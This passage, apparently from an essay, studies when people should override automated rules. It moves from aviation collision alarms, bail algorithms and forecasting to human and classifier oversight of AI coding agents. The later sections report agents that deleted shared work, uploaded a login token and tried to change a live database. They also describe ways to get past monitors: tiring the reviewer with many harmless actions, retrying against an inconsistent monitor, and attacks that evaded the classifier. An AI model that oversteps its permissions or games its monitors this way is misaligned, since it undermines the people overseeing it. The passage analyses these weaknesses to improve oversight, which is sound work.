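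Obeying a TCAS order can also be dangerous, for example if the aircraft can't climb without losing too much speed. In the United States, crews may decline an order if it would endanger the flight or if they have definitely seen the other aircraft and can keep clear of it. The international pilots' association warns that an aircraft visible from the cockpit may not be the one that set off TCAS, according to FlightGlobal. Good visibility doesn't seem to explain most of the disobedience. Pilots are less likely to see each other in time at high altitude, but Michalski and Drozdowski found that they often failed to follow orders there too. The study did not investigate pilots' reasons.

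Airbus has dealt with part of the problem by making the automation use the information that had justified many of the pilots' overrides. When a "traffic" warning sounds shortly before the aircraft reaches its assigned altitude, the autopilot now slows the climb or descent, so TCAS is less likely to issue an order.

#### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths above southern Germany. One controller in Zurich was responsible for both while his colleague rested. Maintenance work had disabled the display that would have warned him about two and a half minutes before the collision. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger but could not reach Zurich by telephone. This account comes from *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004) by the BFU, Germany's air accident investigators.

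The Zurich controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds later, as its crew began descending, TCAS ordered the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The Boeing's captain obeyed. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb, but the pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The controller, unaware of either order, repeated his instruction. Both aircraft kept descending and collided at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people on board.

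Either safeguard would probably have been enough if both crews had followed it. The BFU concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not also acted. If both crews had obeyed TCAS, one aircraft would have climbed and the other descended. They collided because one crew followed the controller while the other followed TCAS. Overriding a rule is especially dangerous when others are relying on it being followed, because they have no way of knowing about the override.

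The Tupolev's crew had some reason to act as they did. Their manual gave the controller's instructions the highest priority, their simulators could not reproduce TCAS orders, and international rules left pilots free to use their "best judgement". BFU accepted that a pilot should in principle have the final decision, but argued that pilots have no better basis for that decision than TCAS does. Pilots must now follow a TCAS order even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft.

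#### When the autopilot carries out the order

On newer Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can carry out a TCAS order, so pilots have to act only if they want to override it. On older aircraft, pilots have to carry out the order themselves. Airbus reports that crews left the autopilot on for 91% of orders in more than 130,000 A350 and A380 flights. This figure can't be compared directly with the 58.7% in the radar study, because a crew that switches the autopilot off may still follow the order by hand.

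A 2011 simulation by SESAR, a European air traffic research programme, suggests that most of the benefit of automatic responses to TCAS comes from fewer refusals (*VR-APFD Validation report for automatic responses to ACAS RA*). When a fifth of pilots ignored TCAS and the rest responded perfectly, 32.3% of the collision risk that would exist without TCAS remained. That fell to 12.5% if every aircraft responded automatically within four seconds and no pilot interfered, but only to 30.9% if the same fifth of pilots still refused.

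The estimate depends heavily on the assumption about refusals. In the radar study, missing and opposite responses together made up about 10% after allowing for reaction time, half the rate in the simulation, so the real gain from automation might be smaller. Slow automation can also increase the risk. With a seven-second delay and the same refusals, the simulated risk rose to 38.6%.

### Judges and bail

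A judge who sets bail has to predict what a defendant will do if released before trial. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) compared the decisions of New York City judges with those of a machine-learning algorithm. The data covered more than half a million bail decisions between 2008 and 2013. The algorithm used the defendant's age, current charge and criminal record to predict whether the defendant would miss a court date, the only risk New York law allowed judges to consider.

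The comparison is difficult because when an algorithm would release a defendant whom the judge jailed, nobody can observe what the defendant would have done. Researchers could assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. But the judge may have jailed them for a good reason that the records omit, such as a threat made in court, and the assumption would then make the algorithm look better than it is.

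Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the problem by using differences in how strict judges were. Cases reached judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. The researchers started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, whose behaviour was known. The algorithm then chose which of them to jail until it was as strict as the next group of judges. It matched those judges' reduction in missed court dates after jailing about half as many additional people as they did.

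The researchers also simulated a policy for the whole city, which required assumptions about the jailed defendants. They estimated that the algorithm could reduce missed court dates by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing missed court dates. No court put the policy into practice. Judges had released nearly half of the defendants whom the algorithm ranked in the riskiest 1%, and more than half of those released failed to appear.

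One explanation for the judges' mistakes is that they treat noise as useful information. A second algorithm, which imitated the judges' usual decisions, did better than the judges. Psychologists had found the same when they compared experts with formulas fitted to the experts' judgements. Whatever the judges noticed in court that was missing from the records seems to have hurt their predictions more than it helped.

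#### The judges who did better

Kleinberg and colleagues compared an algorithm with judges who did not have it. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) studied judges who received an algorithm's recommendation and could override it. A judge who overrides it only to release fewer defendants will see less misconduct among those released, without being any better at predicting misconduct. The researchers therefore compared each judge's results with those the algorithm alone would have achieved at the same release rate.

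About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of their overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked and to overreact less to striking events. The researchers describe this evidence as suggestive, and it does not establish that teaching other judges the same habits would make them perform as well.

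A court could in theory allow only its best judges to override the algorithm. But it would have to identify them from past results, and some judges with good results in one year will just have been lucky. The court also couldn't see how the people a judge jailed would have behaved if released. Angelova and colleagues dealt with this by comparing many judges with randomly assigned cases, which a small court could not do.

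The results also depend on how good the algorithm is. Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) analysed a randomized trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which judges saw a defendant's risk score in only some cases. The simple score used age and criminal history. Seeing it did not make the judges' decisions more accurate, and decisions based on the score alone would have been less accurate than the judges' own. A weak rule makes more errors for people to correct, so they can improve on it without being especially good at predicting.

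### Managers who adjust a recommendation

Managers often have a business reason to overrule a formula, and their companies later find out whether the override was right. Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li (2018) studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire anyone. After testing began, new employees stayed about 15% longer. The researchers counted an override whenever a manager hired a yellow applicant while a green one was available. The managers who did this most often hired people who left sooner.

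If managers had used knowledge that the test missed, those who overrode it more often should have had better results. These managers may have valued something other than how long people stayed, such as speed or friendliness, but the researchers found no sign that their hires were more productive.

#### Large and small changes to sales forecasts

Evidence from sales forecasting is more favourable to human judgement. Robert Fildes, Paul Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies that supplied or sold products such as food and medicines. Software produced a statistical forecast from past sales, which a manager could then change. The researchers compared both versions with actual sales. In three of the four companies, the managers' changes made forecasts more accurate on average.

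Larger changes to the forecasts tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. A small change can't help much even when it is right, since raising a forecast by 20 units can reduce its error by at most 20. Managers also need less reason to make a small change. A manager who cuts a forecast by half has usually heard something specific, for example that a large customer has left, while one who raises it by 2% may just be reacting to last month's random rise in sales.

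Changes that lowered a forecast were also much more likely to improve it than changes that raised it. Upward changes were more often in the wrong direction, which the researchers attributed to optimism. A sales manager may also confuse what the company hopes to sell with what it will probably sell.

Managers chose which forecasts to change, so these comparisons don't show that larger changes would help everywhere. They probably made large changes when the software lacked an important fact, such as a planned promotion. A company would gain nothing by requiring managers to make bigger changes, but it could ban changes below a certain size and ask for a reason for larger ones. This would be one way to make overriding harder, as discussed earlier.

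Letting people adjust a statistical model's forecasts even slightly can make them more willing to use it. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2018) asked people to predict students' test scores and let them choose between a model and their own judgement. Many more chose the model when they could adjust its predictions by a few points, and they were almost as willing when they could make only very small adjustments. People who could adjust the model made more accurate predictions, mainly because they used it more and not because their adjustments were good.

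### People and AI systems together

Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments, published between 2020 and mid-2023, that measured how well people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together performed. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own.

Whether people improved on the AI's answers depended on which was more accurate alone. In one experiment on identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they were right 90% of the time. In another, on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right only 69% of the time. People who are good at a task seem better able to tell when to trust the AI. When they are worse at it than the AI, many of their corrections replace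 a right answer with a wrong one.

Nearly all of these experiments used systems much weaker than those of 2026, so as a measure of what AI can do they are now mainly of historical interest. But the pattern continued with a newer system in a randomized trial by Ethan Goh and colleagues (2024). Fifty doctors diagnosed written cases, half of them with access to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. Doctors with access scored 76%, only slightly more than the 74% scored by those without it, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without access.

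People can still improve on the results of an AI that is better than they are, but perhaps not by overruling it. Nikolas Zöller and colleagues (2025) combined lists of possible diagnoses from doctors and five language models for more than 2,000 medical cases. A formula that merged the lists did better than the doctors alone or the models alone, because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. A doctor's opinion could affect the merged result but not decide it. The doctors also gave their opinions independently, so the AI could not have influenced them.

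#### When people are reluctant to correct a machine

Human oversight can also fail because people override too rarely. In a 2026 experiment published in *PNAS Nexus*, teachers reviewing overly harsh grading corrected it less often when it came from an AI than when it came from a person. Human review may therefore help a student less when the grader is an AI than when it is an equally harsh person.

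This problem can exist alongside the one found in the studies of judges and hiring managers, who overruled formulas too often. A person can overrule a machine when it is right because they trust their own judgement, and accept its output when it is wrong because checking takes effort. Counting overrides does not show which of these errors people are making, so an organisation also needs to check a sample of the verdicts they left unchanged.

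#### A trial in breast screening

The best recent evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from a trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden. Gommers and colleagues published the full results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* in *The Lancet*. Half the women received standard screening, in which two radiologists read every X-ray. For the other half, software first rated each X-ray's cancer risk. One radiologist read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, with the software's marks to guide them. In both groups, radiologists decided which women to call back for further tests.

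Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, with no more false alarms. Earlier results from the same trial showed that it also reduced the number of readings by 44%. The percentages come from the following counts, where the missed cancers are those that doctors diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening:

| | Found at screening | Missed | Share found |
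|---|---|---|---|
| With AI support | 338 | 82 | 80.5% |
| Two radiologists | 262 | 93 | 73.8% |

Most of the improvement came from finding more cancers at screening rather than missing fewer. If the AI-supported group had also missed 93, its detection rate would still have risen to 78.4%. The 12% fall in missed cancers could be due to chance. Some of the additional cancers may have grown too slowly ever to cause harm, and only longer follow-up can show how many lives earlier detection saves.

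The trial tested the software and radiologists together, with no group in which the software alone decided whom to call back, so the results can't show whether the radiologists improved on its decisions. They do show the value of using software to direct people's attention. The radiologists spent less time on images that were almost certainly harmless and looked twice at the ones most likely to show cancer.

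### When overrides help

The people who were more successful at overriding a rule usually had information that the rule did not use. The best judges used relevant facts from outside the algorithm's data, and the managers who made large cuts to forecasts had probably heard news that was not yet in the sales figures. A pilot about to level off knows the assigned altitude. The extra information has to be relevant, and the person has to give it the right weight. Nearly every judge sees the defendant, yet most still did worse than the algorithm.

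People learn to improve on a rule through feedback. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein (2009), who had long disagreed about expert intuition, agreed that it is trustworthy only where the environment is regular enough to learn from and people find out whether they were right. Weather forecasting meets both conditions, and the next day's weather shows forecasters whether they were right to change a computer's forecast. Nate Silver reported in *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) that, by the US National Weather Service's own figures, its forecasters made computer predictions of rain about 25% more accurate.

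An overseer often gets only half of this feedback. A judge hears about released defendants who commit crimes, but never learns which jailed defendants would have caused no trouble. An operator who stops a process seldom learns whether continuing would have been safe. Both see the harm from being too lenient but little of the harm from being too strict, so experience can make them more cautious without making them better at telling safe cases from dangerous ones. Pilots who face a TCAS order once in several years get almost no feedback of either kind.

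#### How rare overrides need to be

Simple arithmetic limits how often overrides can be useful. Suppose the only choice is to allow or stop, and both kinds of error are equally harmful. Let *e* be the share of cases that the rule gets wrong and *o* the share in which a person overrides it. An override is correct only if the rule was wrong, so the correct overrides can't exceed *e*, and the mistaken ones must be at least *o* − *e*. Therefore

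greatest possible gain in accuracy = *e* − (*o* − *e*) = 2*e* − *o*.

People who override a rule more than twice as often as it is wrong make decisions less accurate, however skilled they are. If a rule is wrong in 5% of cases and a person overrides it in 20%, accuracy falls from 95% to 85% even if the overrides correct every error. In practice people miss some errors, so overrides start to lower accuracy at less than twice the rule's error rate.

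As rules and AI systems improve, people have fewer chances to override them usefully. When a system is right 90% of the time, people might usefully override it in up to 20% of cases. At 99%, the limit falls to 2%. People who keep overriding at their old rate will then do harm, even if their judgement is as good as before.

The limit is looser when one kind of error is much worse than the other. With the fuel tank, for example, an overflow does far more harm than a needless stop.

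An organisation can test whether its own people improve on the rule by recording the rule's result, the person's decision and the outcome. Where a mistake would do little harm, it could also follow the rule in a random sample of disputed cases, to see some of the outcomes that overrides normally hide. This takes longer when overrides are rare. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, at least 59 of 100 overrides would have to be correct to give good evidence that they help more often than not. At one override a month, collecting 100 would take more than eight years, and by then the organisation might have changed both the rule and the people.

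## People and automated checks as monitors of AI agents

An AI coding agent can ask its user for hundreds of decisions a day, whereas people get few chances to override a collision alarm. Coding agents write software by editing files and running commands, some of which can delete data or publish secrets. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a manual mode in which the user must allow or refuse most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network before the agent takes them, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

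A later review of the finished code would miss some of the harm these requests are meant to prevent because, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out, the effects of an agent's actions may never appear in the code it produces. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that agents inside the company had deleted shared copies of work after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to restructure a live database. Anthropic attributes these incidents to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to help but did more than the user wanted.

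### Approval fatigue

Most actions that an agent asks about are harmless, so a user who always clicks "approve" is nearly always right, which encourages approval fatigue. Claude Code users approved 93% of requests according to the March article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026).

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 97% of the actions if 97% were safe. Users' efforts to avoid the requests are better evidence of carelessness. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

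Attentive users may still be unable to judge what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent approve everything automatically. In 31, the request showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run the script setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) similarly draws on older research on security warnings, which suggests that showing people a request does not ensure they understand it.

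*From Delegation to Action Approval* cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. Some may have switched from checking each step to watching the work as a whole.

### An automated check in place of the user

Anthropic's alternative to manual approval is called auto mode. The company introduced it in March 2026 and made it the default for individual and team subscribers in August. It works in three steps:

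1. Fixed lists settle the simplest cases. They let the agent read and search files, and edit files within the project, where the user can reverse a mistake. Users can add their own rules for what to allow or block.
2. A trained classifier decides most of the rest. It is a language model that receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into approving something.
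3. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions again.

Auto mode is only partly a fixed rule. Its designers described in ordinary language more than twenty kinds of action to block, and a language model judges whether an action fits one of the descriptions and whether the user authorised it. Tests of auto mode therefore show how well a trained classifier works with fixed lists around it, but provide little evidence about fixed rules alone.

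### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Before changing the default, Anthropic compared the classifier with people. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring.

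Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and the classifier stopped 937 (89%). Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more requests. The classifier's rate did not change with session length.

Fatigue accounts for only a small part of the gap. Even early in a session, testers let 83% of the dangerous commands through, so regular breaks might have raised the share they caught overall from 13.6% to about 17%. The decline during a session may not be entirely due to fatigue. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures for early and late requests come from different people, and those who got through more than 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers.

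#### What a second check would add

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

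If either the tester or the classifier could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%, barely more than the 89.0% the classifier stopped alone. If their errors had been independent, 9.5% of the commands (11.0% × 86.4%) would have got past both, and together they would have stopped 90.5%.

The difference of about one percentage point looks small because the testers caught so few commands overall. They stopped 15% of the commands that the classifier caught but only 5% of those it missed. If the testers' errors were independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed, but they caught 6. A shortfall that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The covariance in the joint miss formula from "When variation in an overseer raises risk" is therefore positive.

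This is evidence against the idea that people and automated checks fail on different cases, at least when the people are answering a stream of routine requests. A more careful reviewer could still add a lot, since catching half of the classifier's 116 misses would raise the combined rate to 94.5%.

#### Reasons for caution

Anthropic was testing its own product and wanted to make it the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something, so they may have read less carefully than a developer whose own database is at stake. The commands were also clearly dangerous, which may suit a classifier better than cases where the danger depends on what the user meant.

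The experiment measured misses but not false alarms, so it can't show which of the two better distinguishes dangerous commands from harmless ones. Still, a reluctance to interrupt useful work doesn't easily explain the testers' low score.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. The sessions involved people's own projects, but users chose their mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. Another limitation is that a language model graded the harm.

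### Misses and false alarms in real use

The March article does give a false-alarm rate. Anthropic ran the check on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%, a range that includes the 11% from August. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any dangerous action that nobody noticed.

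In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might have asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change without meaning to let it overwrite the project's history. Users have information that the classifier lacks in these cases, because they know what they meant.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested Anthropic's classifier on 128 requests that were deliberately vague about the scope or risk of the task. The classifier missed a far higher share of dangerous actions than in Anthropic's own test. Neither rate applies to every user, because precise instructions produce fewer ambiguous cases. Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. After Apollo Research, an AI safety company, shared attacks that had got past it, its miss rate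 on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

#### Choosing how strict to be

The classifier has a fast first stage that errs towards blocking and a slower second stage that rechecks whatever the first one flags. The first stage alone missed 6.6% of the overeager actions and wrongly blocked 8.5% of the harmless ones. Adding the second stage cut the false alarms to 0.4% but raised the misses to 17%.

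If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage prevents about 809 false alarms and adds about one miss over 10,000 actions. The second stage is worth having unless a miss is more than about 780 times as bad as a false alarm. A miss could easily be that bad, because a false alarm usually means one retry, while a miss could let an agent destroy a company's database.

However, a stricter check would also return the user to answering requests sooner, because that happens once a session reaches its limit of twenty blocks. If the system checked every action and wrongly blocked 8.5% of them, false alarms alone would reach the limit after about 235 actions. At 0.4%, they would take about 5,000 actions.

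In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode's check was "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and in August it still advised users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. The experiment gives no reason to reject that advice, because it tested people answering routine requests, not people who had set out to examine one important change. It does suggest that people are likely to review an important change poorly when it appears in a long series of routine requests.

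### Plans and single actions

People push back more often when an agent asks them to approve a plan instead of a single action. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of single actions. Users see fewer plans than actions, and a plan gives them more information. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of permission systems, notes that the most common kind of request shows only a command, on a single line.

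A user may reject a plan because they prefer another design, so a rejection does not always mean that a danger was averted. Approving a plan also gives no protection if the agent departs from it. But the figures support having people review the plan and an automated check review the separate steps. This is similar to Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi's proposal to save a person's attention for decisions that need judgement.

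An automated check can also find every problem and still fail to prevent half of them, if it passes the decision to a person. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of emails and travel. The assistant took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Yan compared three arrangements:

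- People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the seven and allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones.
- In a second group, a language model screened the actions first. It flagged all seven for the person to decide, and people approved 46% of them.
- People in a third group wrote rules in advance for four kinds of action, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unnecessary actions that came back to them. This group blocked only about 40% of the seven.

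The first group did far better than the 13.6% in Anthropic's experiment. They answered only 18 requests, in about two minutes, and each request described the action in plain language. More than a third of the actions went beyond the task, so problems were not rare. But the two studies measured different things. Yan's simulation used no real money or messages, and nothing in it was as dangerous as the commands in Anthropic's experiment. Some approvals in the simulation were probably not mistakes, since a traveller may be happy for an assistant to call the airport.

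### When more requests make oversight worse

If a reviewer tires, each additional request leaves less attention for the ones that follow. Turan (2026) modeled this effect mathematically in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, using a simulation rather than a study of human reviewers.

In the model, an automated guard scores the risk of 125 actions by a coding agent. It allows those below a threshold and sends the others to a person. Turan deliberately chose difficult actions, and two-thirds of them were dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to some number of requests, called the capacity. After that, the chance of catching a dangerous action falls by two percentage points with every request until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25,

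chance of catching request number *n* = 1 − 0.02 × (*n* − 25), but never less than 0.2.

The reviewer catches 60% of dangerous actions by the 45th request and only 20% from the 65th onwards. Sending the person too few requests means that the guard lets danger through by itself. Sending too many means that the person does. The safest threshold lies between the two:

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Danger that gets through at that share | Danger that gets through if the person sees everything |
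|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action behind many harmless ones. Suppose the guard sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer who begins to tire after about 25 requests. After 50 harmless actions, the reviewer has answered 44 requests and has about a 40% chance of missing the malicious one. If the guard sends only 26%, the attacker needs about 100 harmless actions before the reviewer begins to tire.

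Turan assumed the shape of the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and acknowledges that the main result follows from that assumption. The testers in Anthropic's experiment did catch less as requests piled up, which is consistent with reviewer fatigue. But they caught 17% at the start, not 100%, so the best threshold for reviewers like them could be quite different. Sending reviewers fewer requests is safer only if the actions the guard stops sending are mostly harmless. A site can also add capacity by sharing requests among several people.

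### Detecting investment fraud

A comparison from finance shows how much the choice of error matters. In *Large Language Models Outperform Humans in Fraud Detection*, Powdthavee (2026) gave twelve investment proposals to seven language models and to 1,201 American adults acting as advisers. Three proposals were sound, three were legitimate but risky, and six were frauds, such as a fund promising a steady 40% a year.

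| | Models that recommended it | People who recommended it |
|---|---|---|
| Frauds | 0% | 13–14% |
| Legitimate but risky | 0.5% | 41% |
| Sound investments | 44% | 78% |

The models never recommended a fraud, but they failed to recommend more than half of the sound investments. Part of their advantage therefore came from being stricter, rather than from being better at telling frauds from sound investments. If both kinds of error mattered equally, and half the proposals were frauds, people would have been right about 82% of the time and the models about 72%.

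The errors are not equally harmful, since a person can lose their savings to a fraud. Suppose one proposal in ten is a fraud and the rest are sound. By the formula for weighing misses against false alarms, the models are then the better advisers if recommending a fraud is more than about 22 times as bad as failing to recommend a sound investment. Failing to recommend is a mild kind of false alarm, because the models gave almost no warnings about the sound funds and Powdthavee counted advice to consult a professional first as no recommendation.

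The models were harder than the people to talk out of a warning. When an enthusiastic client pressed them, 16 to 26% of people said they had dropped their warning, depending on the type of fraud and how the client had first described it. The models dropped theirs in 0 to 8% of replies. One older model, GPT-4o mini, weakened its warnings much more than the others. Resistance to pressure would be useful in a monitor that has to refuse an eager user or a persistent agent. However, most of the frauds were obvious and the people were members of the public, so the study can't show how the models would compare with professional fraud investigators.

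### How consistent AI reviewers are

Supporters of fixed rules want the same verdict each time, and AI reviewers come close to this on clear cases but not on difficult ones. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), one model judged which of two answers was better for 50 questions, ten times each, with its "temperature", which controls how random its output is, set to zero. The model gave the same verdict all ten times on 40 questions. On the other ten, verdicts flipped 32% of the time, and the rate across all 50 was 6.4%.

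*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found the same pattern with two other models on 29 tasks, at a setting that allows more randomness. Many verdicts never changed, while a few were close to a coin toss. Yan asked a model ten times what each of 20 software tools could do. The labels for each of the ten clear tools never changed, but for five of the ten difficult ones, the model gave different answers about the kind of action involved.

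Irrelevant details can also change a verdict. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) swapped the order in which each model saw two answers. On one set of questions, the two most stable models changed their verdict about 2% of the time, and the least stable model did so 38% of the time. Newer models generally did better. *Rating Roulette* (2025) reported that, on one benchmark, one model gave the same judgement in three runs only 61% of the time.

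Most of these models were choosing between answers or grading them, not deciding whether to block an action, so the percentages may not apply to monitors. If they do, an agent could exploit the variation by trying again. For example, if a monitor wrongly allows a borderline action one time in three and its verdicts are independent, an agent that tries three times has about a 70% chance of getting the action through. A limit on repeated blocks, like the one in auto mode, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the agent may succeed before reaching the limit.

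A consistent reviewer can still be a poor one. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had Claude models review 90 proposed changes to a widely used piece of software. All the changes had passed the usual tests, but 55 were wrong by a stricter standard. The researchers repeated 20 reviews by the strongest model, Opus 5.5, and none of the verdicts changed, though with so few repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%.

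Yet the same model, at the same setting, accepted 25 of the 55 wrong changes, and it accepted 37 at a setting that made it do less work. Some of those acceptances may have been reasonable, because for 32 of the 55 the original request may not have required what the stricter test checked. Shen and colleagues found that more thorough checking caught errors, but the repeated reviews suggest that just asking the model again would have caught few or none.
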